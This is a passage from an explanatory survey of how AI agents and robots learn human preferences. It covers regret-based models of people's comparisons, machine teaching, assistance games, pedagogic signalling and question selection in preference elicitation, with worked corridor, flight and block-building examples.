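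When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be right. A person who judged by partial return without error would rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing with either prize, so her comparisons could never show whether the agent should gamble. A person who judged by regret would prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action when the prize was 11.

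The first person would be more informative if she sometimes picked the worse clip, and did so more often when two clips were close in quality. The frequency of her mistakes would then show how large the differences are.

The partial-return model has another flaw, which noise doesn't remove. Suppose engineers add 2 to the reward for every step in the corridor, so that each step earns 1 instead of −1. Every two-step clip gains 4, so the predicted comparisons between clips don't change. But the robot now does best by wandering forever instead of reaching the goal. Adding the same amount to every reward is dangerous when the agent can affect how long the task lasts. It was harmless in the flight example because the traveller took one flight either way.

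Under the regret model, the added reward would change which moves are optimal, and therefore the predicted comparisons. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons covering every pair of clips are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The highest-ranked clips have zero regret and contain only optimal moves, so together they show the optimal moves in every state.

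This model is harder to fit because calculating regret requires V*, which changes whenever the algorithm revises its estimate of the rewards. Solving the whole task again after each revision would be too slow, so Knox and colleagues prepare a collection of policies in advance and record how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy would encounter from each position. Multiplying these amounts by the current reward weights gives each policy's value, and the algorithm uses approximately the highest value in place of V*.

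### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned a game in which a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares had coins that added a dollar or roadblocks that took one away. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most positions. This made it a fairly demanding test for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

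Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the answers people actually gave. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, while a model that always predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.69. The regret model fitted better, but neither fitted closely. The regret model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 0.57 and the partial-return model about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

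There was also more direct evidence that people looked beyond the rewards in the clips. The researchers grouped pairs of clips that had the same difference in partial return. In the two groups large enough to test, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

The regret model also needed less data. When the researchers trained on sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, it led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. But the data included a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected only to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policies did worse than random moves.

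These results come from a single game whose rewards the participants had just learned. They support the idea that people consider where a clip leads, but they don't show that people can judge this in an unfamiliar or much harder task.

### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

Most engineers still use the partial-return model. If people judge by regret, the function these engineers fit to people's comparisons is an estimate of A*, but they treat it as a reward function and train the agent to maximise it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies the consequences of this mistake.

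With a perfect estimate, the mistake does little harm. In the corridor, the fitted function would give 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, which equals the true reward after shaping with V*. An agent that maximised it would walk straight to the goal. In the paper's tests on 100 simulated grid tasks, using artificial comparisons generated by the regret model, Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantages. The paper suggests this could explain why the partial-return model has worked so well in practice despite fitting people poorly.

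Real estimates are less reliable, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant. A function that gives 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away fits people's comparisons as well as one that gives 0 and −2. But with the first function, a robot earns 1 each time it steps away and then back, so it does best by going back and forth forever. This happens in the corridor whenever the added constant is greater than 1. If the constant is too low, the robot still reaches the goal, but the same error could make it stop a task that it should keep doing indefinitely.

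The agent can avoid the problem by taking the action with the highest score and ignoring future scores, since adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. The paper compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores in 1,080 training runs, and the two performed differently in only 75. In 73 of these, the difference depended as expected on whether the best available loop had a positive total score and on whether the agent was supposed to finish the task.

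Engineers who want to keep using reinforcement learning can include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. Comparing these clips with others helps determine whether continuing to move is better than having finished. In the experiments, this brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0, which is what the highest advantage should be.

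The paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Engineers typically fit a chatbot's reward model to comparisons between single responses and ignore how a response affects the rest of the conversation, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the model's scores are rewards, because a response that pleases the user now may lead to a worse conversation. The same training code is correct if the scores are advantages, because an advantage already includes the later consequences.

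This interpretation of why the method works is attractive, but it requires annotators to consider the rest of the conversation. An annotator who sees two answers to a medical question may be able to tell which is clearer. To compare their advantages, she would also have to anticipate what the user will ask or do next.

### Can designers make people fit the model?

Designers can try to get people to behave more like the model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. All participants first learned the game's rewards, so the aim was to change how they used those rewards to compare clips, not what they valued.

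In the simplest method, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it but didn't tell people to use the number. In another experiment, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them feedback on practice comparisons, and then removed the numbers. In the last, they changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked other groups either which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judging by partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage judging by regret.

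The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranked higher. The first figure in each pair is for the control group and the second is for the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
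| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but a designer can only do this if she already knows the true rewards, and then she doesn't need the comparisons. The experiment still shows that people can follow either model fairly well when they have the information it assumes. Teaching is more practical, and it worked about as well when people stayed in the same game.

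When people moved to a new game about a spaceship, only the partial-return training carried over to their choices. Calculating regret means estimating the best possible final score, which is more work than adding up the score so far. The group trained on regret said they found it harder to stay focused and were worse at the calculation, yet they agreed with their rule more, with an average rating of 6.6 out of 7 against 4.8 for the partial-return group. Regret training also had less room to improve people's choices, because the control group already followed regret 72.9% of the time.

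Every control group in the table followed regret more often than partial return. This adds support to Knox and colleagues' finding, though it comes from some of the same researchers and similar games.

Changing the question is the easiest option, but it had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A question meant to encourage a third model, in which people judge by outcomes including luck, instead moved their answers closer to regret. Designers would need to test a new wording before relying on it.

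Better agreement with a model usually led to better learned reward functions, even for the regret training that didn't noticeably change people's choices in the spaceship game. One exception was the partial-return training in the original game, where people followed the model well but the reward functions learned from their answers often produced poor behaviour. The randomly generated clips contained too few pairs in which only one clip reached the destination early, so the comparisons left the constant uncertain. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

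In every experiment but the first, each group had only nine or ten people. Each person made about 50 comparisons, and the statistical tests treated these as independent. Answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

In the game, the researchers knew the true rewards and could check that the training had led to better reward functions. Outside the laboratory, where annotators have their own values, training them to follow a rule could hide something they care about. People trained on partial return in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, so they were often giving answers they didn't fully endorse.

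Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers might also collect separate answers for different models and combine them. For example, a person judging outcomes can tell an agent that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a person judging decisions can tell it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

Regret compares a move with the best one available, so even a perfect move scores only 0. But human trainers usually praise good work, and how much they praise it often depends on what they have come to expect.

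In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback on its actions. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects in the future, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. In the corridor, a robot using TAMER would go towards the goal as long as its trainer rated a step towards it higher than a step away.

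TAMER works best if the trainer's opinion of an action stays the same during training. James MacGlashan and colleagues reported in 2017 that it often changes. Whether people gave positive or negative feedback on a decision depended partly on the learner's current policy. They designed an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as an action's advantage over the agent's current policy rather than over the optimal policy.

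Suppose the robot has a 25% chance of stepping towards the goal on its next move and will walk straight there afterwards. Its expected total is 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × (−7) = −6.5. A step towards the goal is 1.5 better than this and a step away is 0.5 worse, so the trainer should praise the first warmly and criticise the second mildly. Once the robot chooses correctly 90% of the time, its expected total is −5.2. A correct step is now only 0.2 better than expected, while a mistake is 1.8 worse.

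An agent designed for fixed scores could respond wrongly to this change. If the trainer stops praising a step the robot has mastered, TAMER may gradually lower its prediction for that step, possibly below its prediction for another action she praised recently. COACH instead makes the preceding action more or less likely in proportion to how positive or negative the feedback is, so its policy stops changing when praise fades.

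Even consistent praise can mislead an agent that treats it as a reward. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 1 point for every step towards the goal and takes away half a point for every step away from it. A person would understand where she wants the robot to go, but a robot that maximises its points can step away and back forever, gaining half a point each time. To prevent this with potential-based bonuses, the trainer would have to penalise each step away as much as she rewarded each step towards the goal.

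In 2019, Mark Ho and colleagues studied whether people teach with this kind of learner in mind. Across three sets of experiments, people were strongly inclined to use rewards and punishments to communicate which behaviour they wanted, and not as incentives for a learner trying to collect as many rewards as possible. An agent that treats the points as messages has no reason to go in circles, because repeating a message doesn't make the wrong direction any better.

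Annotators can also use comparisons to communicate with the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A reward model fitted to those answers would represent what the annotators wanted the system to learn, which may differ from what they would have chosen for themselves.

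## How should an informed provider teach, and how should the agent read the teaching?

A provider who knows the answer can choose the examples the agent learns from, which can greatly reduce the number it needs. Suppose a traveller will pay up to some limit for a nonstop flight, and the booking program has to learn that limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. Each example is a fare marked "yes" or "no". If her limit is $412, the program can't pin it down until it has received a yes at $412 and a no at $413. With fares drawn at random, it would need about 1,500 examples on average to get both. If the program picks the fares itself, it needs about 10, because it can start at $500 and halve the remaining range each time. The traveller already knows her limit, so she can teach it with just the two examples at $412 and $413.

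*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses a threshold like this one to introduce machine teaching, the study of how to choose training examples that lead a particular learner to a known answer. To get its error below ε, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε. If it asks well-chosen questions instead, it needs only about log(1/ε) of them, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speedup. A teacher can get the learner's error below ε with two examples, however small ε is.

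Telling the program "$412" would be even quicker, but *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) assumes that the teacher can use only examples. This assumption is often realistic, since few people could state their exact weights.

The teaching dimension is the number of examples a teacher needs in the worst case, and it depends on how the learner uses them. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out that if the limit could be any real number, no finite set of examples would rule out every limit but the true one. But a support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, can learn the exact limit from two examples, one on each side at equal distances, because it puts the limit midway between the nearest yes and the nearest no.

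A learner that knows it is being taught may need even fewer examples. If the program expects the traveller to show it the highest fare she would accept, $412 is enough on its own. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a version of the teaching dimension that relies on this awareness. But the program could be wrong about why she showed it $412. If that is just the fare she paid last time, the program will set her limit too low.

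### Teaching a reward function

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies machine teaching to preferences. The teacher knows the true reward weights and chooses feedback that rules out as many other weights as possible. The teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback establishes that one path is at least as good as another.

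The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the provider can give. In one small grid task with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one implies that its path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank two bad paths or two paths with different starts, while demonstrations show only which paths are best. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or presses of an off switch.

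Even unlimited feedback may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. Suppose every path across a room covers the same amount of rug. The owner can't use that room to show the robot how much she cares about the rug, so she also has to teach it in another room. The paper's algorithm therefore chooses environments first, adding whichever one can reveal the most new information, and then chooses feedback within them in the same way.

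The researchers tested this on two sets of 50 simulated grid tasks, holding out a fifth of each for evaluation. In one set, the robot lost no reward on the unseen tasks with any kind of feedback, and in the other, which contained lava, it lost almost none. It lost more when the teacher picked the same amount of feedback at random. With random feedback in the lava tasks, the robot learned more from the off switch than from comparisons. The teacher tended to press the switch just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

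### The assistance game

Machine teaching aims only at what the learner will know afterwards. But people often teach while they are trying to get something done, and the best way to do a task may teach it badly. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate.

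The assistance game combines both aims in one reward. It starts with a random state of the world and random human preferences θ, drawn from a probability distribution that the human and the robot both know. Only the human observes θ, which stays fixed. In each round, both players see the current state, choose actions, see each other's choices and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Their actions then determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players can earn more if the robot learns θ, even though the rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn.

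The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, which is different from adopting her desires. If the robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some rather than want coffee itself.

The planner's shortcut treats both players as one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her true θ, and the coordinator uses her action to update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state.

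The robot's belief is all it needs to remember from the past. If two different histories lead to the same state and the same belief, any plan has the same expected reward after either one.

### Why an expert should sometimes hold back

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the human can do better by not acting like an expert. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

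The robot gets no more information after the human's turn, so it should act as if θ equalled the mean of its belief, m. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), and making 50 staples and 50 paperclips is worth 50. The robot should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

An expert who ignores the robot makes whatever is worth most on her own turn: two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

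| The human makes | The robot makes | Joint reward | Joint reward at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the expert's two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. If the human makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total rises from 46.92 to 51. The robot believes that θ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads to the right action.

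The same table shows that one of each is better for her than two staples if 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than two paperclips if 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. A robot that expects her to use these thresholds has no reason to change its responses. Two staples now imply a θ between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so the robot still makes 90 staples. After one of each, the mean is still 0.5. Since neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, this is an equilibrium.

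Averaged over every θ, the joint reward rises slightly, from 69 to about 69.27, because only about 11% of possible θs fall between the thresholds. Even if the robot had known θ from the beginning, the average would have been about 69.28, so the human's choice among three actions conveys nearly everything the robot needs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated navigation task. The human steered a robot around a grid for the first half, and then the robot started from a random position and moved by itself. Rewards depended on either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point on the map. In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was but little else. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward.

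The researchers produced the instructive demonstrations with an algorithm that balanced the reward along the path against how well the path would convey θ. They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights. The instructive demonstrations led to less lost reward and more accurate estimates of the reward function, with both 3 and 10 features.

The instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable human. A robot that expected random movements learned nothing from them. One that expected perfection also did badly, because many values of θ have the same optimal path and the human had no way to show which was hers. The simulated human knew which algorithm the robot was using, so these results show how much good teaching could achieve but don't measure how well people teach.

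### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

A pedagogic provider chooses her actions partly for what the agent will learn from them. A pragmatic agent expects this and interprets her actions accordingly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate both with a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In each round, the human and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

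Suppose the human ignores the robot's need to learn and picks at random among the ingredients her dish requires. If she starts with bread, the robot learns little, because she would do this half the time if she wanted a sandwich and a third of the time if she wanted soup. The probability of a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes first if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. In tests with different numbers of recipes, optimal pairs always made the right dish, while pairs with a human who ignored the robot's need to learn failed up to half the time.

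Solutions like this previously took too much computation for all but tiny games, because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. With two ingredients, the human has three possible actions, so for six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Combined with the robot's three actions, that makes 2,187 options per step, and each additional recipe triples the number.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each of the human's actions. The human knows θ and can predict these responses, so the planner can calculate her best action for each θ and ignore every other rule. That leaves only the robot's three actions to choose between. They prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

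With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the planner knows how her choices depend on the value of each action. The human still has to predict how the robot will respond, which is demanding for a first-time user.

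An agent can also learn from the examples a teacher chose not to give. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the teacher picks one example at a time from a random batch. The learner adjusts its model both to fit that example, as usual, and to explain why the teacher preferred it to the rest of the batch. The teacher assumes that the learner only fits the chosen examples, so that the two don't reason endlessly about each other's reasoning. Although this assumption is false, Yuan and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the learner still learns faster than one that only fits the examples.

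### Signalling a goal in one move

Planning through a whole game is still too slow for many robots. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the human can reveal her goal with a single action and the robot can quickly work out what that action means.

In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. She must put her block at the side if she wants the wide shape, but she can put it in either place if she wants the tall one.

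A literal robot assumes that she picks at random among correct moves. Suppose it initially assigns probability b to the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, this rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape and completes the tall one. For any b below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more reliable doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

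A pragmatic robot models the human as trying to get the right response from a slightly unpredictable literal robot. She would put her block on top if she wanted the tall shape, since this leaves the literal robot in no doubt, and at the side if she wanted the wide shape. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, even if it previously considered that shape very unlikely.

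The method works when each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. The tall shape meets the second condition because the human can start with either block. The paperclip example doesn't, because the human gives up a little reward to signal. When both conditions hold, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. The computation time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

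The proof also assumes a perfectly rational human. With b = 0.2 and a literal robot that chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1, a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side would raise the probability of the wide shape to only about 0.31 if it expects a human with β = 1, and to about 0.71 if it expects β = 5. The robot will therefore act on the human's signal only if it expects her to be quite reliable.

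### When the person is not teaching

The more serious problem is that the person may not be signalling at all. She might put a block at the side just because it belongs there. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan prove that it is always worse for a robot to interpret a literal person as a teacher than to interpret a teacher literally.

A pragmatic robot paired with a literal person can't do better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person. The literal robot is designed to be the best partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't improve on it there. Replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one can't make the literal robot do worse, because the pedagogic person chooses her actions to get the best from it.

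The block example shows what is at stake. Suppose that people want the wide shape 20% of the time, as the robot expects. The pragmatic robot trusts their signals completely, and both robots then choose the best response to their beliefs. They would build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who picks any correct move | 80% | 60% |
| Person who signals | 80% | 100% |

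The pragmatic robot does worse with the first person because, when she wants the tall shape, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide one. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of people signal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this objection by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is a good point in the block example. Someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot, but someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to put her block on top next time. The argument is much weaker if she uses the robot only once, or if a mistake has serious consequences.

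How much people teach without being asked therefore matters. In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some signs that people do behave pedagogically with a robot. In their simulations with four recipes, human-robot pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human was pedagogic, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she was not pedagogic, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

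A robot can also avoid committing to either interpretation. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that choose what to ask about and get yes-or-no answers, much as a music service suggests albums and records whether the listener likes them. A listener might approve a mediocre jazz album because she expects the service to suggest better jazz next. A service that takes her answer literally will overrate the album, while one that accounts for her strategy can infer what she wants it to suggest.

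A system can learn much faster if it recognises the teacher's strategy. With only two options and a teacher who steers perfectly, a single answer identifies the better one, because yes means "stay with this" and no means "try the other". A system that treats each answer as a noisy rating has to ask about both options several times. Peltola and colleagues combine the two models to allow for both kinds of teacher, and the system learns from the answers how much weight to give each. In simulations and a user study, learning improved when teachers planned their answers and when the system had a model of the teacher.

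### Learning a shared code

So far, the human and the robot have worked out what a signal means by reasoning about each other, but they could also learn it through repeated interaction. Suppose the traveller can communicate with the booking program only by pressing one of five buttons, which have no agreed meanings. On each trip she has one of ten possible needs, and the program responds to the button by booking one of five kinds of ticket. There are 5¹⁰ ways for her to assign a button to each need and 5⁵ ways for the program to assign a ticket to each button, which makes about 30 billion possible pairs of strategies.

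Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide algorithms for both players in this kind of repeated game. The algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds.

The algorithms search over the program's list of tickets for each button, because the traveller can always press whichever button is best for her current need. Improving the ticket for one button adds less when the others already serve her well. These diminishing returns make it possible to find a list worth at least 63% of the best one without checking every list. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

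The players also have to coordinate. The traveller's algorithm rarely changes her code, and the program's algorithm quickly relearns what the buttons mean after each change. If they agree beforehand on a sequence of button presses to announce each change, the shortfall grows only as about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would then be on the order of 0.01 instead of 0.1, with a maximum reward of 1 per round.

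These guarantees rest on assumptions that would often fail with real users. The traveller's needs can change from trip to trip, but they can't depend on what the program booked earlier. The program must observe how good each trip was for her, whereas the robot in the paperclip example acts without observing its reward. The traveller must also follow her half of the algorithm, which recalculates her code from all her past needs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the results to long tasks with a single fixed preference, such as cooking a meal together.

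## Which questions should an agent ask about preferences it cannot see?

Many travellers will never think about how to teach a booking program, so the program may have to ask them for the information it needs. Each question takes up time and patience, and some answers aren't worth the trouble. The value of a question is how much better the program's best decision is expected to be with the answer than without it, minus the burden of asking.

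Suppose the program estimates a 60% chance that the traveller wants the morning flight and a 40% chance that she wants the evening one. The right flight is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If the program doesn't ask, it should book the morning flight, which is worth 0.6 on average. Asking her reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1.

If her answer is always right, the program always books the right flight and the expected worth rises to 1. If it is right 80% of the time, she says "morning" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After that answer, the probability that she wants the morning flight rises to 0.48/0.56, or 86%. After "evening", the probability that she wants the evening flight is 0.32/0.44, or 73%. The program should follow her answer in both cases, so it books the right flight 80% of the time.

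| Her answer is right | Expected worth after asking | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

If her answers are right only 60% of the time, "morning" raises the program's belief that she prefers the morning flight to 69%, while "evening" lowers it to 50%. The program learns something from either answer, but neither gives it a reason to book a different flight. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if her answers are right more than 70% of the time.

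Even a reliable answer is useless if it can't change the decision. If the evening flight is full, the program has no reason to ask whether she would have liked it.

### Asking just enough

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this rule to decisions about prenatal testing. Two tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome, and both increase the risk of miscarriage. One is more accurate and available earlier, but riskier. The best choice depends heavily on how a woman weighs these outcomes, yet the usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

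The program's model contained 108 possible outcomes, each worth between 0 and 1 to the woman. To learn how much an outcome was worth to her, the program asked whether she would prefer that outcome for certain or a gamble that gave the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If she prefers the certain outcome, it is worth more than p to her. Interviewers traditionally repeat this question with different values of p until the person changes her answer, then start again with the next outcome. Chajewska, Koller and Parr instead estimated a prior from other women's preferences. Their program asked whichever question had the highest value and stopped when the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a threshold.

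They tested the method on the recorded preferences of 51 women. The program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 with the loose threshold and at most 0.015 with the strict one. But the worst losses were 0.28 with the loose threshold and 0.087 with the strict one, which is a reason to prefer the longer interview for a decision this serious. The test probably also made the interview look easier than it would be, because the answers came from records and not from women who could get tired or misunderstand a question.

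This program's rule considers only one question at a time, so it can stop asking too early. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example, recast here as a choice of holiday. Six towns lie around a lake, and a traveller loves two neighbouring towns and dislikes the other four. The program assigns equal probability to all six neighbouring pairs. A town she loves is worth 0.95 to her and one she dislikes 0.05. The options are six tours, each of which takes her to one of two neighbouring towns at random, and a mountain hotel that is certain to be worth 0.75.

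If the program asks nothing, it should book the hotel, because every tour is worth only 0.35 on average. Suppose it asks whether she loves one particular town. If she says yes, two pairs remain, and the best tour is worth 0.95 if the program guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it doesn't. The average is 0.725, still less than the hotel. If she says no, the best tour is worth only 0.5. The question therefore has no value by itself, and neither does any other, so a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing.

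But two or three questions are enough to identify the pair. If each question carries a penalty of 0.02 and she makes no mistakes, the interview has an average total penalty of about 0.05 and leads to a tour worth 0.95.

Boutilier treated the whole preference interview as a POMDP, the same kind of model that planners use for assistance games. The hidden state is the person's preferences, each question carries a penalty and changes only the agent's belief about them, and the final decision ends the interview. Planning this way takes later questions into account, but exact planning is hard because preferences can vary continuously. With four outcomes, Boutilier's approximate method took more than three hours to train and could then pick each question in a fraction of a second. Its estimates were so rough that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

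These methods also need a prior, which a designer may not have. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared ways to choose questions without one, by trying to reduce the largest possible loss from the decision. Suppose there is also a midday flight worth 0.7 to the traveller whatever she prefers. The morning flight could be worth 1 less to her than the best choice, while the midday flight could be worth at most 0.3 less, so a cautious program would book the midday flight. A reliable answer would reduce that possible loss to zero, so the question is worth asking even if asking reduces the value to her by 0.1.

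### Questions people can't answer

Robots often learn from people's comparisons of clips, and they can choose which clips to show. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm that constructed pairs of driving clips for people to compare. Each pair was meant to rule out as much of the remaining space of possible reward functions as it could, an approach called volume removal. The algorithm learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or couldn't construct new clips.

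This approach can favour questions that are very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. It considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To divide the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see the difference.

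The fare example in the previous section has the same problem. A program that keeps halving the range will eventually ask the traveller whether she would pay $412 but not $413. Chajewska, Koller and Parr note that people's answers are least reliable near the point where they would change their minds. Their program usually avoided such questions, although they hadn't designed it to.

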